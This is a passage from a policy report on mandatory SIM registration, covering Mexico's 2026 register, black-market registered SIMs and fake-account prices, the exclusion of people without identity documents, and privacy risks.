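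The number of registered lines has since grown quickly. By November it had passed 100 million, or 83.5% of all lines, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Registro de líneas celulares supera los 100 millones en México* (2026). By 5 December it had reached 107.8 million, more than the country's 103.2 million mobile phone users, according to Periódico Correo's *México vincula 107 millones de líneas móviles al registro obligatorio de celulares* (2026). Mexico has therefore shown that it can get most people to register, but these figures don't measure whether extortion has fallen.

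The search turned up no national extortion figures for 2025 and 2026 that could be compared with these dates. A November headline in a local newspaper, Pulso Diario San Luis' *Al alza, las extorsiones telefónicas* (2026), described phone extortion as rising in the state of San Luis Potosí. By then, more than half of the deadlines had passed nationwide. One state's trend can't establish whether registration reduced crime, just as the national trend couldn't in 2010.

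Even good national figures would be hard to interpret, because registration is not the only change. Cancino (2026), in *Bloquear teléfonos usados para extorsionar*, reports that a new complaints centre will be able to block phones used for extortion, which victims can report by calling 089. If extortion falls in 2027, the fall could be due to the centre, the register or both. The suspensions have also given criminals a new pretext for fraud. Expansión's *La suspensión de tu línea telefónica puede ser usada para engañarte* (2026) warns that fraudsters may call people whose lines are at risk and ask for personal data or WhatsApp codes, supposedly to restore service. Registration could therefore increase some kinds of phone fraud for a few months even if it reduces them later.

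### A test using the last digit

Mexico's staggered deadlines allow a test that avoids these problems. The following test is this report's own suggestion and does not appear in the sources on the current register.

The last digit of a phone number is unrelated to how dangerous its user is, so before August 2026, numbers ending in 0 and numbers ending in 9 should each have made up about a tenth of the numbers that extortionists called from. From mid-August, every working line ending in 0 had to have a name attached, while a line ending in 9 could keep working without one until the end of December. If registration discourages extortionists from using a line, complaints about calls from numbers ending in 0 should have fallen in late August compared with complaints about numbers ending in 9. The same drop should then appear for each digit after its own deadline, roughly every two weeks.

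The comparison has to sort complaints by the caller's number, not the victim's. Fraudsters who pretend to restore service will target people whose digit has just come up, so complaints sorted by the victim's number would rise for reasons unrelated to deterrence. If complaints are sorted by the caller's number, those extra calls should be spread across all the digits still in use.

This design rules out most rival explanations. Only the deadlines affect calls from one digit at a time, whereas a recession, a police operation or a new complaints centre should affect calls from all ten digits alike.

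Its main limit is that offenders can switch numbers. Suppose victims report 1,000 extortion calls a week, 100 from numbers ending in each digit, and the first deadline has just passed for numbers ending in 0.

| What offenders do after the deadline | Calls from numbers ending in 0 | Calls from each other digit | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Half of those using numbers ending in 0 give up | 50 | 100 | 950 |
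| Half of those using numbers ending in 0 switch to other digits | 50 | about 106 | 1,000 |

In the last two rows, the drop for numbers ending in 0 is almost the same, but only one row involves less crime. The test could therefore show that offenders avoid registered lines, but not, by itself, that they commit fewer offences. The total would help distinguish the two cases, although other events in the country also affect it. Switching to another unregistered Mexican line should become harder as more deadlines pass, and by January there should be none left to switch to. Offenders could still use a foreign eSIM, which the CRT has already warned about, or a line in someone else's name. A count of extortion calls from foreign numbers would reveal some of that switching.

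A finding of no change would be easier to interpret. If extortionists kept calling from numbers ending in 0 as often as before, registration would not even have led them to change SIMs, and it would be hard to argue that registration was deterring them from crime. Supporters could still say that police were now catching more of them.

Many people linked their lines well before the deadline, so each deadline changed the status of only a minority of lines, and the effect on complaints would be correspondingly small. If there were only a few complaints a week, chance variation would hide this effect, though researchers could combine the results for several digits. They would also have to allow for the groups' different sizes and exclude calls that display a false number. The analysis requires no new personal data, and the authorities would need to publish only the date of each complaint and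 the last digit of the caller's number. The most useful data are from August to December 2026, before the last deadline removes the comparison group.

### Evidence on investigations

The last-digit test measures whether registration deters crime. To find out whether registration helps solve crimes, police would have to record, each time they looked up a number, how the registered person was connected to the phone's user and whether having the name saved time. A few hundred extortion cases would be enough to show whether Huerta or Levy was closer to the truth about straw registrants.

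Mexico could collect this information during the same months. In September, detectives investigating calls from a number ending in 0 would usually have found a registered name, while those investigating a number ending in 9 would more often have found none. If they identified the caller in 30% of the first group and 10% of the second, that would be strong evidence that registration is useful. Equal rates would suggest that the names were not helping. Switching could also distort this comparison, because the offenders who stay on registered lines may be the careless ones whom the police would have caught anyway.

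For the longer term, surveys asking people whether they have been victims of phone crime would be better than police counts, because they include victims who never report the crime. Countries that abandon registration, as Mauritius did, are also worth studying. A lasting rise in phone crime there, compared with similar countries that kept their mandates, would be some of the first real evidence that registration had been preventing such crime.

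## The trade in registered SIM cards and what it shows about cost

Supporters of SIM registration expect it to make each SIM more expensive for criminals. Black-market prices are one way to check this without relying on crime statistics, which have been largely inconclusive. Black-market SIMs work normally because somebody has registered them, but not under the user's name.

### Where the SIMs come from

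These SIMs come from four main sources. The source determines which name police find when they trace a SIM and how best to cut off the supply.

| Source | Name the police find | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Straw registrant | A relative, friend or stranger who lent or sold their name | A limit on SIMs per person |
| Stolen identity | A victim who may know nothing about the SIM | A biometric check, unless thieves have copied the biometric too |
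| Complicit seller | The seller, or an earlier customer | Audits and penalties for sellers |
| Foreign SIM | None in the national register | Action against people who import and sell them |

The sources overlap, since a dishonest seller may also use stolen identities. Invented names weakened Mexico's first register, but they matter less where operators check customers against a government database.

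The Pakistan Telecommunication Authority (PTA) blocked 1,838,689 SIMs between January and July 2026, according to Dunya News' *PTA blocks over 1.83 million illegal SIMs in first seven months* (2026). Almost half, 903,230, were in the names of people who had died. Another 244,357 were linked to cancelled or expired identity cards, and the PTA described the remaining 691,102 only as illegal. It also carried out 25 raids on illegal sales of foreign SIMs, which led to 37 arrests and the seizure of 8,051 cards.

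The total overstates the criminal trade because a SIM in a dead person's name may belong to a widow who still uses her late husband's number, not just to a fraud ring that has bought up old lines. Blocking either SIM closes a gap in the register, but only blocking the fraud ring's removes a threat.

### Stolen fingerprints in Pakistan

Better checks do not appear to have solved the problem in Pakistan, where shops have matched buyers' fingerprints against the national identity database for more than a decade. In September 2026 the National Cyber Crime Investigation Agency told a parliamentary committee that it had recovered the fingerprints and biometric data of 600,000 citizens in a raid, according to Dunya News' *NCCIA recovers biometric data of 600,000 citizens during raid* (2026). One suspect, arrested in Faisalabad, had 195 active SIMs, 16 smartphones and 81 bank cards. The agency's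 director said criminals were using the stolen data and the SIMs for large-scale financial fraud.

Pakistan limits each person to five SIMs, so registering 195 SIMs requires at least 39 identities. Stolen fingerprints can provide these identities without the need for straw registrants, who might reveal the scheme. If the victims had no SIMs already, 600,000 identities could be used to register 3 million.

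The PTA's chairman told the same committee that the authority had blocked 18 million SIMs issued fraudulently in other people's names. That is equal to a sixth of the lines that subscribers had re-registered by fingerprint. The total has no stated start date, so some of the blocked SIMs may be older than the fingerprint checks. The authority has also fined phone companies a total of 4.5 billion rupees. That is 250 rupees for each blocked SIM, too little to give a company much reason to turn down a doubtful sale.

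Criminals have more than one way to collect fingerprints. The chairman described a woman in Rajanpur who gave her thumbprint because someone told her she needed it to receive rations. A SIM issued in her name was later used in a terrorist act. The chairman also acknowledged that some mobile company employees had helped leak customers' data.

Macdonald (2026) reports in *Pakistan weighs iris biometrics for SIM registration as identity theft persists* that Pakistani officials say stolen fingerprints continue to undermine biometric registration, which has led to calls for a second biometric. Requiring an iris scan would make the fingerprints criminals already have much less useful, but it wouldn't stop straw registrants, who can have their own irises scanned. Thieves could also start collecting iris scans, and victims can't change an iris or a fingerprint as they would a password.

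This case also gives some support to checked registration. Criminals would not have gathered 600,000 sets of biometric data if a made-up name were enough to get a SIM, so the fingerprint check made them do extra work. But most of that work happens only once, and after a ring has the data and a way to use it, each additional SIM may cost very little.

### Sellers who register the SIMs themselves

Indonesia made face checks compulsory for new numbers on 1 July 2026 (CNN Indonesia, *Aturan dan Cara Registrasi Kartu SIM Pakai Verifikasi Wajah*, 2026). Within three weeks, the communications ministry had found sellers who activated SIM cards by scanning their own faces and then sold the cards to customers (Iskandar, *Komdigi Bongkar Trik Nakal Penjual Akali Registrasi Biometrik Kartu SIM*, 2026).

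In these cases the technology worked correctly. The seller's face matched the seller's official record, and the system could not detect that somebody else would use the phone. Many of the buyers were probably ordinary customers who were glad to skip a face scan, but a fraudster could buy one of these cards at the same counter.

On 23 July the heads of all the mobile operators met the minister, Meutya Hafid, and made a joint commitment on the new rules. The ministry wants each operator to make sure that all its partners and sales outlets comply, according to *Perkuat Pengawasan Registrasi Biometrik, Komdigi Ingatkan Operator Pastikan Kepatuhan hingga Gerai* (Asmardika, 2026). But in November the ministry was still reporting sales of active SIMs registered under traders' identities, as well as problems with the face checks, according to *Registrasi Biometrik Nomor HP Capai 41,49 Juta* (Nafian,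 2026).

A SIM registered in a shopkeeper's name is more useful to the police than one in an invented name, because they can find the shopkeeper, who may remember the buyer or have a camera over the counter. The same face on hundreds of registrations should also stand out in the operator's records. If hundreds of people each registered one SIM for someone else to use, they would look like ordinary customers.

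New registrations were running at 250,000 a day in late July, fewer than before the face checks, according to a headline on the news site that published Asmardika's article. Fraudsters may have been buying fewer throwaway SIMs, but it is equally possible that sellers were activating less stock in advance or that honest customers had given up on registering.

South Africa, which does not require face scans, has the same problem. Since 2011 its law has largely required operators only to record a customer's identity and proof of address, and corrupt retailers have exploited this. Malinga reports that in 2023 the law firm Baker & McKenzie, acting for the company Premium Ideas South Africa, wrote to a parliamentary committee about SIMs that sellers register before any customer has bought them. The firm warned of an "obvious and direct risk" of more crime, money laundering and terrorism. Retailers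 have had little to fear from selling such cards because the authorities have hardly enforced the law.

Sri Lanka is at an earlier stage. Police and other agencies told the telecommunications regulator that illegal activity involving SIM cards had increased significantly over the previous two to three years, according to Daily FT's *TRCSL to tighten SIM card regulations amid rise in misuse*. The regulator says people obtained the SIMs "through informal methods". It plans to require a live photograph from anyone buying a new SIM, probably from the end of 2026. It hopes to start identifying the users of all the country's nearly 30 million SIMs in 2027.

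Requiring a live photograph should stop sellers from registering boxes of SIMs with photocopied identity cards. Indonesia's experience suggests that some sellers will then use their own faces. Sri Lanka would therefore also need to limit how many SIMs one person can register and check the sellers' records.

### The people whose names are on the SIMs

If detectives had looked up the number used in the terrorist act, they would have found the name of the woman from Rajanpur. An unregistered SIM would have given them no name, which would have been worse for the investigation and better for her. The more police trust the register, the harder it is for someone in her position to convince them that the SIM isn't hers.

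The PTA advises people to check which SIMs are registered in their names and block any that others are using, to avoid legal trouble (Soomro, 2026, *PTA urges citizens to check SIMs registered against their CNICs*). The advice is useful, but it leaves victims to discover the fraud themselves. People also need to repeat the check, because a criminal who has their fingerprint can register another SIM later. In a country that limits the number of SIMs per person, fraudulent SIMs may also use up the victim's allowance.

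Other victims lose money. Geo News' *Dead phone, drained account* (2026) describes how biometric fraud was used against two members of Pakistan's National Assembly. One of them, Farhan Chishti, landed in Islamabad on 12 January with a phone that could not make calls or receive messages, and at first suspected a network failure. A sudden loss of service can mean that someone else has obtained a replacement SIM for the number. The operator then sends calls and texts to the new card, including the security codes that banks use to approve payments.

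Strict registration could make this kind of theft more profitable. Banks have more reason to accept a phone number as proof of identity if the operator has checked its owner's fingerprint, and they will then also trust a thief who gets past that check.

Straw registrants are different because they agreed to take part. At the September committee meeting, Pakistan's state minister for interior, Talal Chaudhry, described a scheme in which people rent out their bank accounts even though, he said, they know they could go to prison. If people will take that risk with a bank account, the threat of prison is unlikely to stop others from lending their names for a SIM. But it may raise the fee they ask, which is what supporters of registration hope for.

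### A price index for fake accounts

Sellers of registered SIMs have good reasons not to advertise their prices, but vendors in the closely related market for SMS verifications publish theirs. When someone opens an account with an online platform, the platform usually texts a code to a phone number to confirm that a real person is signing up. SMS verification vendors use thousands of SIMs and virtual numbers to receive these codes for customers, who can then open fake accounts without owning a SIM.

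Researchers at the University of Cambridge launched the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index to track what it costs. The first version, in July 2024, covered 546 platforms and 198 countries and territories, according to the index's *Methodology*. Dek, Roozenbeek and colleagues published an analysis of the data from 25 July 2024 to 27 July 2025 in *Science* in December 2025.

The team identified 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic and concentrated on the top ten. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, four of these supply the prices at any one time, and the team keeps others in reserve. A script collects the price and available stock for each combination of country and platform, and the index weights its averages by stock. If one vendor offers 9,000 verifications at $0.10 and another offers 1,000 at $1.00, the weighted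 average is $0.19, whereas a simple average would be $0.55.

Weighting prices by stock shows roughly what a bulk buyer would pay, but it complicates comparisons between countries. A US number costs about $3 for WhatsApp and 8 cents for X, according to Reuters' *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers*. If the published national averages are also weighted by stock, a country whose vendors stock mostly WhatsApp verifications will look expensive even if its SIMs are cheap.

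Samuel Woolley of the University of Pittsburgh, who reviewed the paper for the journal, told Reuters that the method was sound. One of the four vendors, SMSPVA, objected to the researchers calling it a "gray market" operator. It said that it complies with the law and that its customers include software testers, marketers and people protecting their personal data. Some purchases are no doubt innocent, so the index is best read as the price of a phone number that doesn't lead back to its user, whatever its purpose.

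### What 1,000 accounts cost

The averages for the study year vary widely between countries. The table also includes Indonesia, where Reuters reports a price of 10 cents or less, and shows which countries had a registration mandate.

| Country | SIM registration mandate | Average price per verification | Cost of 1,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes | $4.93 | $4,930 |
| Australia | Yes | $3.24 | $3,240 |
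| United States | No | $0.26 | $260 |
| United Kingdom | No | $0.10 | $100 |
| Indonesia | Yes | $0.10 or less | $100 or less |
| Russia | Yes, by most accounts | $0.08 | $80 |

A thousand accounts verified with Japanese numbers cost 19 times as much as with American numbers and more than 60 times as much as with Russian ones.

These sums assume that every verification works. When the researchers tried to open US Facebook accounts, numbers from one large vendor worked 21% of the time, while another vendor's worked more than 90% of the time. If buyers had to pay for failed attempts at the average US price, 1,000 working accounts would cost about $1,240 from the first vendor and at most $290 from the second. The University of Cambridge attributes much of the difference to virtual numbers, which are cheap but are now recognised and blocked by many platforms.

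The sums may also be higher than what a criminal who owns the SIMs would pay. *Identity Amortization* (2026), a paper on the cost of creating fake identities, illustrates this with older prices that Thomas and colleagues collected for phone-verified Google accounts. A single code cost $0.14 and verified one account. A bulk SIM cost between $0.14 and $0.42, and the paper assumes that each could verify five accounts. On those figures, 1,000 accounts would need 200 SIMs, costing $28 to $84 in total, compared with $140 for individual codes.

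Vendors spread their costs in the same way. Dek says that one SIM can serve hundreds of platforms, so vendors recover its cost from popular apps and then profit from all the others. A simple formula shows why this matters for registration:

price of one verification ≈ (SIM price + cost of getting round registration) ÷ verifications sold per SIM + other costs

Suppose a straw registrant charges $5 to register a SIM. Registration then adds $1 to the price of each verification if the vendor sells five from that SIM, and 5 cents if it sells 100.

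A verification costs $4.67 more in Japan than in the United States. If other costs are the same and vendors sell 20 verifications per SIM in both countries, then by the formula a usable Japanese SIM would have to cost them about $93 more than an American one. That seems like a lot for a SIM and the use of someone else's name, so vendors may instead be selling fewer verifications from each Japanese SIM, or charging more because they have few competitors.

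### Does regulation raise the price?

The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIMs and to rules requiring photo identification, and argues that SIM regulation could discourage online manipulation. The prices are consistent with that view but don't establish it, because both countries have expensive SIMs as well as strict rules. Dek himself emphasizes the cost of SIMs, saying that fake accounts have higher prices in countries where SIMs cost more. If a Japanese SIM would be expensive even without an identity check, the check may add little to the price of a fake account.

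Indonesia is strong evidence that a mandate alone doesn't make fake accounts expensive. Customers there already had to register before the face checks began, yet Indonesian verifications cost no more than those from Britain, where anyone can buy a SIM without giving a name. Russia, where verifications cost even less, appears to be another example, although the Cambridge announcement doesn't discuss its registration rules.

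Virtual numbers could explain part of this. Vendors can get them in bulk from companies that supply businesses, without sending anyone to a shop to register a SIM. A low national average price could therefore mean that criminals evade registration cheaply or that they don't need SIMs. Separate prices for physical SIMs and virtual numbers would show which explanation is right. Either method works for someone who only wants fake accounts.

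Vendors keep millions of verifications available for Britain, the United States, Canada and Brazil. The first three have no registration mandate, so the supply there may be large because anonymous SIMs are easier to collect in bulk. But these are also large or wealthy countries whose accounts are in demand, which could explain the supply too.

The index's data allow better comparisons. Australia and New Zealand are neighbours with similar incomes, and only Australia has a mandate. If verifications were just as expensive in New Zealand, identity rules would be a poor explanation for Australia's price. If they were much cheaper there, and SIMs cost about the same in both countries, the Cambridge team's argument would be much stronger.

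Changes within a country would be even more informative, because SIM prices are unlikely to jump on the day a law changes. Mauritius withdrew its mandate in December 2024, midway through the study year. If registration had been keeping prices up, Mauritian verifications should have become cheaper over the following months compared with those from similar countries. By the same reasoning, the price of Indonesian verifications should have risen after face checks began in July 2026, though the effect might be small at first because vendors could keep using older lines. Japan's stricter document checks will provide another test from April 2027.

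Even if a mandate raises the price of local numbers, many buyers can avoid the increase by using numbers from another country. Facebook and Instagram accounts work much the same wherever the phone number comes from, and Roozenbeek points out that an account registered in Russia can post about American elections without most users noticing. Someone who wants 1,000 such accounts will choose the $80 price over the $4,930 one. For these platforms, the price that matters is the lowest in the world, whatever registration law any single country passes.

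Telegram and WhatsApp are different because other users can see the phone number, and with it the country. The researchers found that prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp in the 30 days before 61 national elections, but they found no link between elections and prices for platforms like Facebook. They suggest that people running influence operations were buying local numbers, which would mean that a national mandate has some effect on messaging apps.

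It also suggests that these buyers don't care much about price. At WhatsApp's worldwide average of $1.02, a 15% increase adds about $150 to the cost of 1,000 accounts, which is trivial for a government or a well-funded campaign. Researchers have uncovered a network of 1,140 automated accounts on X, and verifying that many would cost about $300 at the average American price and about $5,600 at the Japanese one. The higher figure might deter a bored teenager or a small-time scammer who expects to earn a few dollars per account, but it would not stop an intelligence service, let alone a company about to spend millions of dollars renting chips.

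The index covers cloud services as well as social media. Vendors sell verifications for Amazon Web Services, Google Firebase and OpenAI, so a text message is already a weak way for a cloud provider to verify a customer's identity.

### Bans on the trade itself

Russia and Britain have acted against the businesses that supply fake accounts, which is a different approach from identifying every phone owner.

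A Russian law banned people from registering accounts on behalf of others, and by September 2025 the main vendors had suspended verifications with Russian numbers, according to the University of Cambridge. Russian numbers had been among the cheapest in the world. The suspension came within months of the study, after the year it covered, so the $0.08 average predates it.

This is better evidence for banning the service than for registering SIMs, but it may not apply to other countries. The researchers think many vendors have ties to Russia, because their websites often use Russian payment systems and contain grammar typical of Russian speakers. Russian police can reach a vendor in Moscow far more easily than British police can. Vendors operating from Russia also kept selling verifications from other countries, so the ban protected Russian numbers without closing the businesses. Some sales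 of Russian numbers may have moved to private channels that the index doesn't cover.

According to the University of Cambridge, Britain became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards that vendors use to receive codes in bulk, in April 2025. The government had not yet implemented the law when the university wrote in December 2025, so the average price of $0.10 does not show whether the law works.

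Unlike registration, a ban on SIM farms doesn't require ordinary customers to show identification, but a vendor can take British SIMs abroad and run them on roaming, out of reach of the British police. Ireland, which also has no registration mandate, would make a useful comparison. If British prices rise after the ban takes effect and Irish prices don't, the ban has probably made British numbers harder to supply. If both stay at a few cents, vendors have most likely moved their equipment abroad.

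## Who loses service under registration laws

Registration laws may cut off honest customers who lack identity documents, even though buyers on the black market can get a working SIM without any. The laws sometimes also cut off people who do have documents.

### How people lose a line

Suppose a government orders subscribers to link every SIM to a national identity number by the end of June. Some people can't get a number because nobody registered their birth. Some have only a voter card, which operators no longer accept. Others live a day's journey from the nearest office, and the trip costs them the fare, a day's wages, and perhaps a fee. A few have a number, but their name is spelled differently in the official record, or their fingerprints are too worn to scan. Someone who has all the right documents may still miss the deadline because they spent June in hospital.

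Women's World Banking's *Why women lack ID* (2026) combines survey responses from women without identification in countries where far fewer women than men have it. Respondents could give several reasons for lacking ID: 47% said they would have to travel too far, 42% lacked the documents they needed to apply, and 35% mentioned the expense. In Guinea and Togo, about two-thirds lacked the necessary documents, and getting those can require the card a woman is applying for.

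Another 23% did not want to share personal information. The Institute of Development Studies' *Why millions of Africans are right to resist mobile SIM card registration* argues that some people leave their lines unregistered because they fear surveillance. They also lose service, even though they may have the required papers.

### How many people lack identification

More than 800 million people, or one in ten, have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*. The total was 850 million in 2021 and just over a billion in 2017. Over half are children whose births were never registered, so fewer than 400 million are adults who might want a SIM.

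Biometric Update's *Major financial inclusion progress made since 2011, World Bank says* reports that 95% of adults in low- and middle-income countries have identification. In Sub-Saharan Africa the share is around 80%, and the region accounts for 412 million of the 800 million people without identification. In nine countries, women are less likely than men to have identification by more than five percentage points, and in Niger the gap exceeds 20.

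Some people without identification still have phones. About 41% of adults without identification told World Bank surveyors that they cannot buy a SIM. The rest may have used a weaker document, borrowed someone's name, or never tried. GSMA's *Uncredentialed and Underserved* (2021) found that up to 24% of people use a SIM registered to somebody else.

The same GSMA survey suggests that a law requiring a national identity card can exclude several times as many people as one that accepts any official document. Up to 43% of people had no national identity card, while up to 7% had no official identification of any kind. These are maximums, possibly from different countries, and the average is lower. Coda Story, a news site, cites GSMA data showing that about 14% of people in low- and middle-income countries lack a national card, mainly women, the unemployed, disabled people and those with little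 schooling.

### Nigeria's barred lines

Nigeria's 2011 SIM-registration rules accepted seven kinds of proof, including a letter from a traditional ruler, but in December 2020 the government told subscribers to link every SIM to a national identity number. It extended the deadline nine times, then ordered operators to bar outgoing calls on unlinked lines from 4 April 2022. By then people had submitted identity numbers for over 125 million SIMs, according to the Nigerian Communications Commission's *NIN-SIM Linkage* (2022). African Business' *Nigeria's mass SIM cancellation hurts small businesses* (2022) puts the number of barred lines at 72 million.

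According to Airtel Africa's *Nigeria NIN/SIM further update* (2022), operators blocked only outgoing voice calls on these lines. Many customers switched to data, but that is little help to someone with a basic phone. Inclusion for All (2024), a Nigerian campaign for financial inclusion, cites a 2023 survey in which 73% of people without an identity number used basic phones and only 10% had access to a smartphone.

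Two operators reported what happened to their barred customers: MTN Nigeria, in its *Unaudited results for the half-year ended 30 June 2022* (2022), and Airtel Africa, in its *Results for the year ended 31 March 2023* (2023).

| Customers | MTN, after three months | Airtel, after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Barred in April 2022 | 19 million | 13.6 million |
| Submitted a number and got service back | 2.6 million | 3.5 million |
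| Submitted a number but still barred | 7.4 million | 2.9 million |
| Had not submitted a number | 9 million | 7.2 million |

The clearest victims are the customers who submitted a number and stayed barred, since many of them had probably done everything the law required. Airtel's chief executive said in 2022 that the company could not verify their details, according to TechCabal's *MTN and Airtel’s H1 2022 reports reveal challenges of operating in Nigeria*. The newspaper BusinessDay blamed a lack of capacity at the national identity agency. TheCable's *Linked but barred* describes a man who could no longer make calls even though he had linked his number before the deadline.

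What happened to customers who never submitted a number is less clear. Some bought a new SIM instead of unblocking the old one. Barred customers made up about 18% of MTN's new connections each month. Others had already stopped using the line. Airtel's accounts give a rough idea of how many barred lines were in use, because an abandoned SIM earns an operator nothing. The company estimated that the bar cost it $110 million in revenue over the year, or about $8 per barred line. Its average customer, across 14 African countries, brings in about $40 a year. Many of the barred lines were therefore in use, but they can't all have belonged to typical customers who then spent nothing for a year.

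### Lines are not people

The number of people who lose service is smaller than the number of lines operators cut off, sometimes far smaller, because one person can hold many SIMs. When Nigeria had issued about 78 million identity numbers, subscribers had submitted them for 125 million SIMs, an average of at least 1.6 per person. The regulator said it had found individuals with more than 100,000 lines in their names, according to Developing Telecoms' *Nigeria's NCC sets one last deadline for SIM registration*.

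Counts of active lines can mislead, as Nigeria's second round of disconnections in 2024 shows. allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2024) reports that active lines fell from 219.3 million in March to 153.3 million in September. Aimuengheuwa's *Nigeria’s SIM-NIN Policy Hits Globacom, 9mobile Hardest* (2024) reports that the losses fell hardest on two companies. If 66 million people had lost phone service, each operator should have lost lines roughly in proportion to its size, so the uneven losses suggest that the two companies' totals had included many disused SIMs.

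The regulator presented the same months as a success. In *NCC announces September 14, 2024 as final deadline for NIN-SIM linkage*, Akintaro (2024) reports that the share of SIMs linked to an identity number rose from 69.7% in January to 96% in August, when 153 million were linked. But 69.7% of the 219.3 million lines active in March is also 153 million. Unless the total changed a lot between January and March, the number of linked lines barely grew, and the percentage rose because unlinked lines dropped out of the count.

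Mexico's regulator likewise seems to have left disused lines out of its total in 2026. Counts of people would be much more useful, and a government could get them by surveying households about who had a working phone before the deadline and who has one now.

### Migrants and refugees in East Africa

The figures for East Africa are less detailed. Privacy International's *Africa* says that Kenya lost more than 1.2 million subscribers after introducing registration, but not how many came back or how many of the lost lines were spares.

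In 2017 Uganda's government required subscribers to verify their SIMs, which Ugandans did with their national identity cards. Many workers on the tea estates around Fort Portal came from Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. They could not apply for a Ugandan card, and most had no passport from home. The UN development finance agency UNCDF found that operators had already suspended quite a number of their SIMs, so the estates could not pay those workers by mobile money. President Museveni extended the verification period by three months, which helped Ugandans still waiting for a card but not workers who were ineligible for one.

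Refugees have a similar problem. Theodorou and Yongo found that 19 of the 20 countries hosting the most refugees required SIM registration. Refugees may lose their papers while fleeing, or leave them behind because the papers would reveal the religion or nationality they are persecuted for. Some avoid registering with the host government in case it deports them.

A host country can solve much of this. In Jordan, Syrians receive an interior ministry card, which they can use to register a SIM and, if the provider agrees, to open a mobile money account. But the card is valid only in the district that issued it, and when Jordan introduced a biometric version in 2015, refugees in towns had to produce identification, an asylum certificate, a health certificate and proof of address to get one.

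### Effects on income and mobile money

The strongest evidence of economic harm comes from Niger. In November 2013 the regulator cut off 1.7 million of the country's 5.4 million mobile subscribers, according to *Niger cuts off third of mobile phones to stop crime* (2013). In *Mobile infrastructure and rural business enterprises*, Annan and Sanoh (2017) used the registration mandate to study what happens to rural households when they stop using mobile phones.

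Richer households are more likely to have both a phone and a business, so comparing households with and without phones would be misleading. Annan and Sanoh therefore used the mandate as an instrumental variable, meaning an outside event that changes phone use for reasons unrelated to how well a household's business is doing. They estimate that losing mobile use through deactivation made a household about 33 percentage points less likely to run a non-agricultural business. The losses were mostly in small income-generating activities, service businesses and the processing of farm products, and there are signs that women lost more.

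That is a very large effect, and the estimate assumes that the mandate affected businesses only through phone use. If the regulator's cut-off fell hardest on places that were declining for some other reason, the estimate would be too high. It also applies only to households that lost mobile use altogether, not to everyone who lost a SIM. Even if the true effect were half as large, it would be a serious harm to people whom nobody suspected of a crime. Jentzsch found that mandates slowed the growth of mobile phone use, which suggests that people outside Niger were harmed too.

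Theodorou and Yongo estimated in 2018 that 530 million people in the 92 countries with mobile money were at risk of exclusion from it because they lacked the identification to open an account in their own name. This is the best-known figure on mobile money, but it is limited evidence about SIM registration. They counted people old enough for official identification who didn't have it, assuming that all of them could otherwise reach a mobile money agent and ignoring whether they had network coverage. For many countries, the underlying data use voter registration as a stand-in for identification, so someone with an identity card who never registered to vote would count as unidentified.

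Mobile money also has its own identity checks, usually imposed by central banks, so most of the 530 million would still face a barrier if their governments repealed SIM registration. For many, a lack of money is a more basic barrier. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 59% of adults without an account say they don't have enough to need one, according to Zawya's *Why 300mln Africans have neither bank nor mobile money accounts*.

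SIM registration does matter for people who have some money and a phone. eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, notes that many mobile money services and digital work platforms require a SIM in the user's own name. In six of the eight economies where the fewest adults have identification, the difficulty that people without ID reported most often was getting a SIM.

### Remedies and their price

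Defenders of registration answer, with some evidence, that exclusion results from bad implementation and that governments know how to avoid it. But most of the remedies either weaken the register or take years.

The simplest remedy is to accept more kinds of document, so that weak proof is enough for a basic line and only larger payments require stronger proof. Theodorou and Yongo recommend this for displaced people, along with accepting cards issued by the UN refugee agency. The gap between 7% and 43% in GSMA's survey suggests it could help many people. But an operator can't check a letter from a village chief against a government database, and supporters of registration say such checks are what make a register useful to the police. Nigeria's government required database checks, and operators barred tens of millions of lines.

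A relative or employer with identity documents can also act as a sponsor and register the SIM. This common practice keeps people connected, but the user can't open a mobile money account in their own name and depends on the sponsor's goodwill to keep the number. To the police, a wife using a SIM in her husband's name looks the same as a criminal using a straw registrant, unless the operator records both names.

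Longer deadlines help people who can get a document but haven't yet. In 2024 Nigeria moved its deadline from 28 February to 15 April, then 31 July, then 14 September, according to Techpoint Africa. Shortly before the July date, MTN barred more customers, then reconnected them on the regulator's orders. Repeated extensions also lead people to ignore the next deadline, which may partly explain why so many lines were still unlinked after nine extensions.

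The most attractive reply is that a mandate can give people their first official identity. Nigerians also need the identity number for banking and several government services, so a person who enrols to keep a phone line gets a lasting benefit. About 10 million of MTN's barred customers submitted a number within three months, and MTN expanded its capacity to enrol people. Nobody seems to have measured how many of those customers had no number before the bar, and some will have had one already but not linked it.

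Enrolment before the deadline would bring the same benefit without the disconnections, but it is slow. Tanzania began registering people for free national identity cards in 2012, and in the latest World Bank survey fewer than 70% of Tanzanians had identification. In Nigeria, early enrolment was concentrated in states with major cities, according to Stears' *NIN registration for SIM*. Women's World Banking recommends mobile registration units for rural areas, female staff where custom requires them, and no fees. Those measures address the obstacles women mention most, but they won't persuade people who avoid registering because they distrust the government.

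### Where exclusion is worst

The number of people a mandate excludes depends on three things:

people excluded ≈ legitimate users × share without accepted proof × share of those who can't get or borrow it in time

If a country has 20 million legitimate phone users, 30% of them lack the required document, and half of those can't get one or find a sponsor by the deadline, 3 million people lose service. If only 2% lack the document, the same law excludes 200,000. A government can reduce the share of users who lack a required document by accepting more kinds of document, and the share of those who miss the deadline by allowing more time, but a stricter proof requirement increases both.

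The damage also depends on what each person loses. A tea picker near Fort Portal whose employer pays by mobile money can lose access to her wages, while someone in Lagos with a smartphone and a second SIM may hardly notice a block on outgoing calls.

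## Registers as a privacy risk: access, leaks and court rulings

People who register keep their service, but their names stay in a database they do not control. Officials may search it too freely, the government may use it beyond its original purpose, or someone may steal it.

### What a name adds

Operators log calls, locations and top-ups even for anonymous SIMs. Suppose a phone is near the same mast every night, and its user calls a cancer clinic on Mondays and exchanges messages with a newspaper. Someone reading those records could identify the user without a register, but it would take some work, perhaps watching a building. A register reduces that work to one query, which links the user's name to everything the operator has already logged for that SIM.

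The search also works in the other direction. An official who has a protest organiser's name can find that person's numbers and then seek the call records for each one.

### Broad access in Germany and Tanzania

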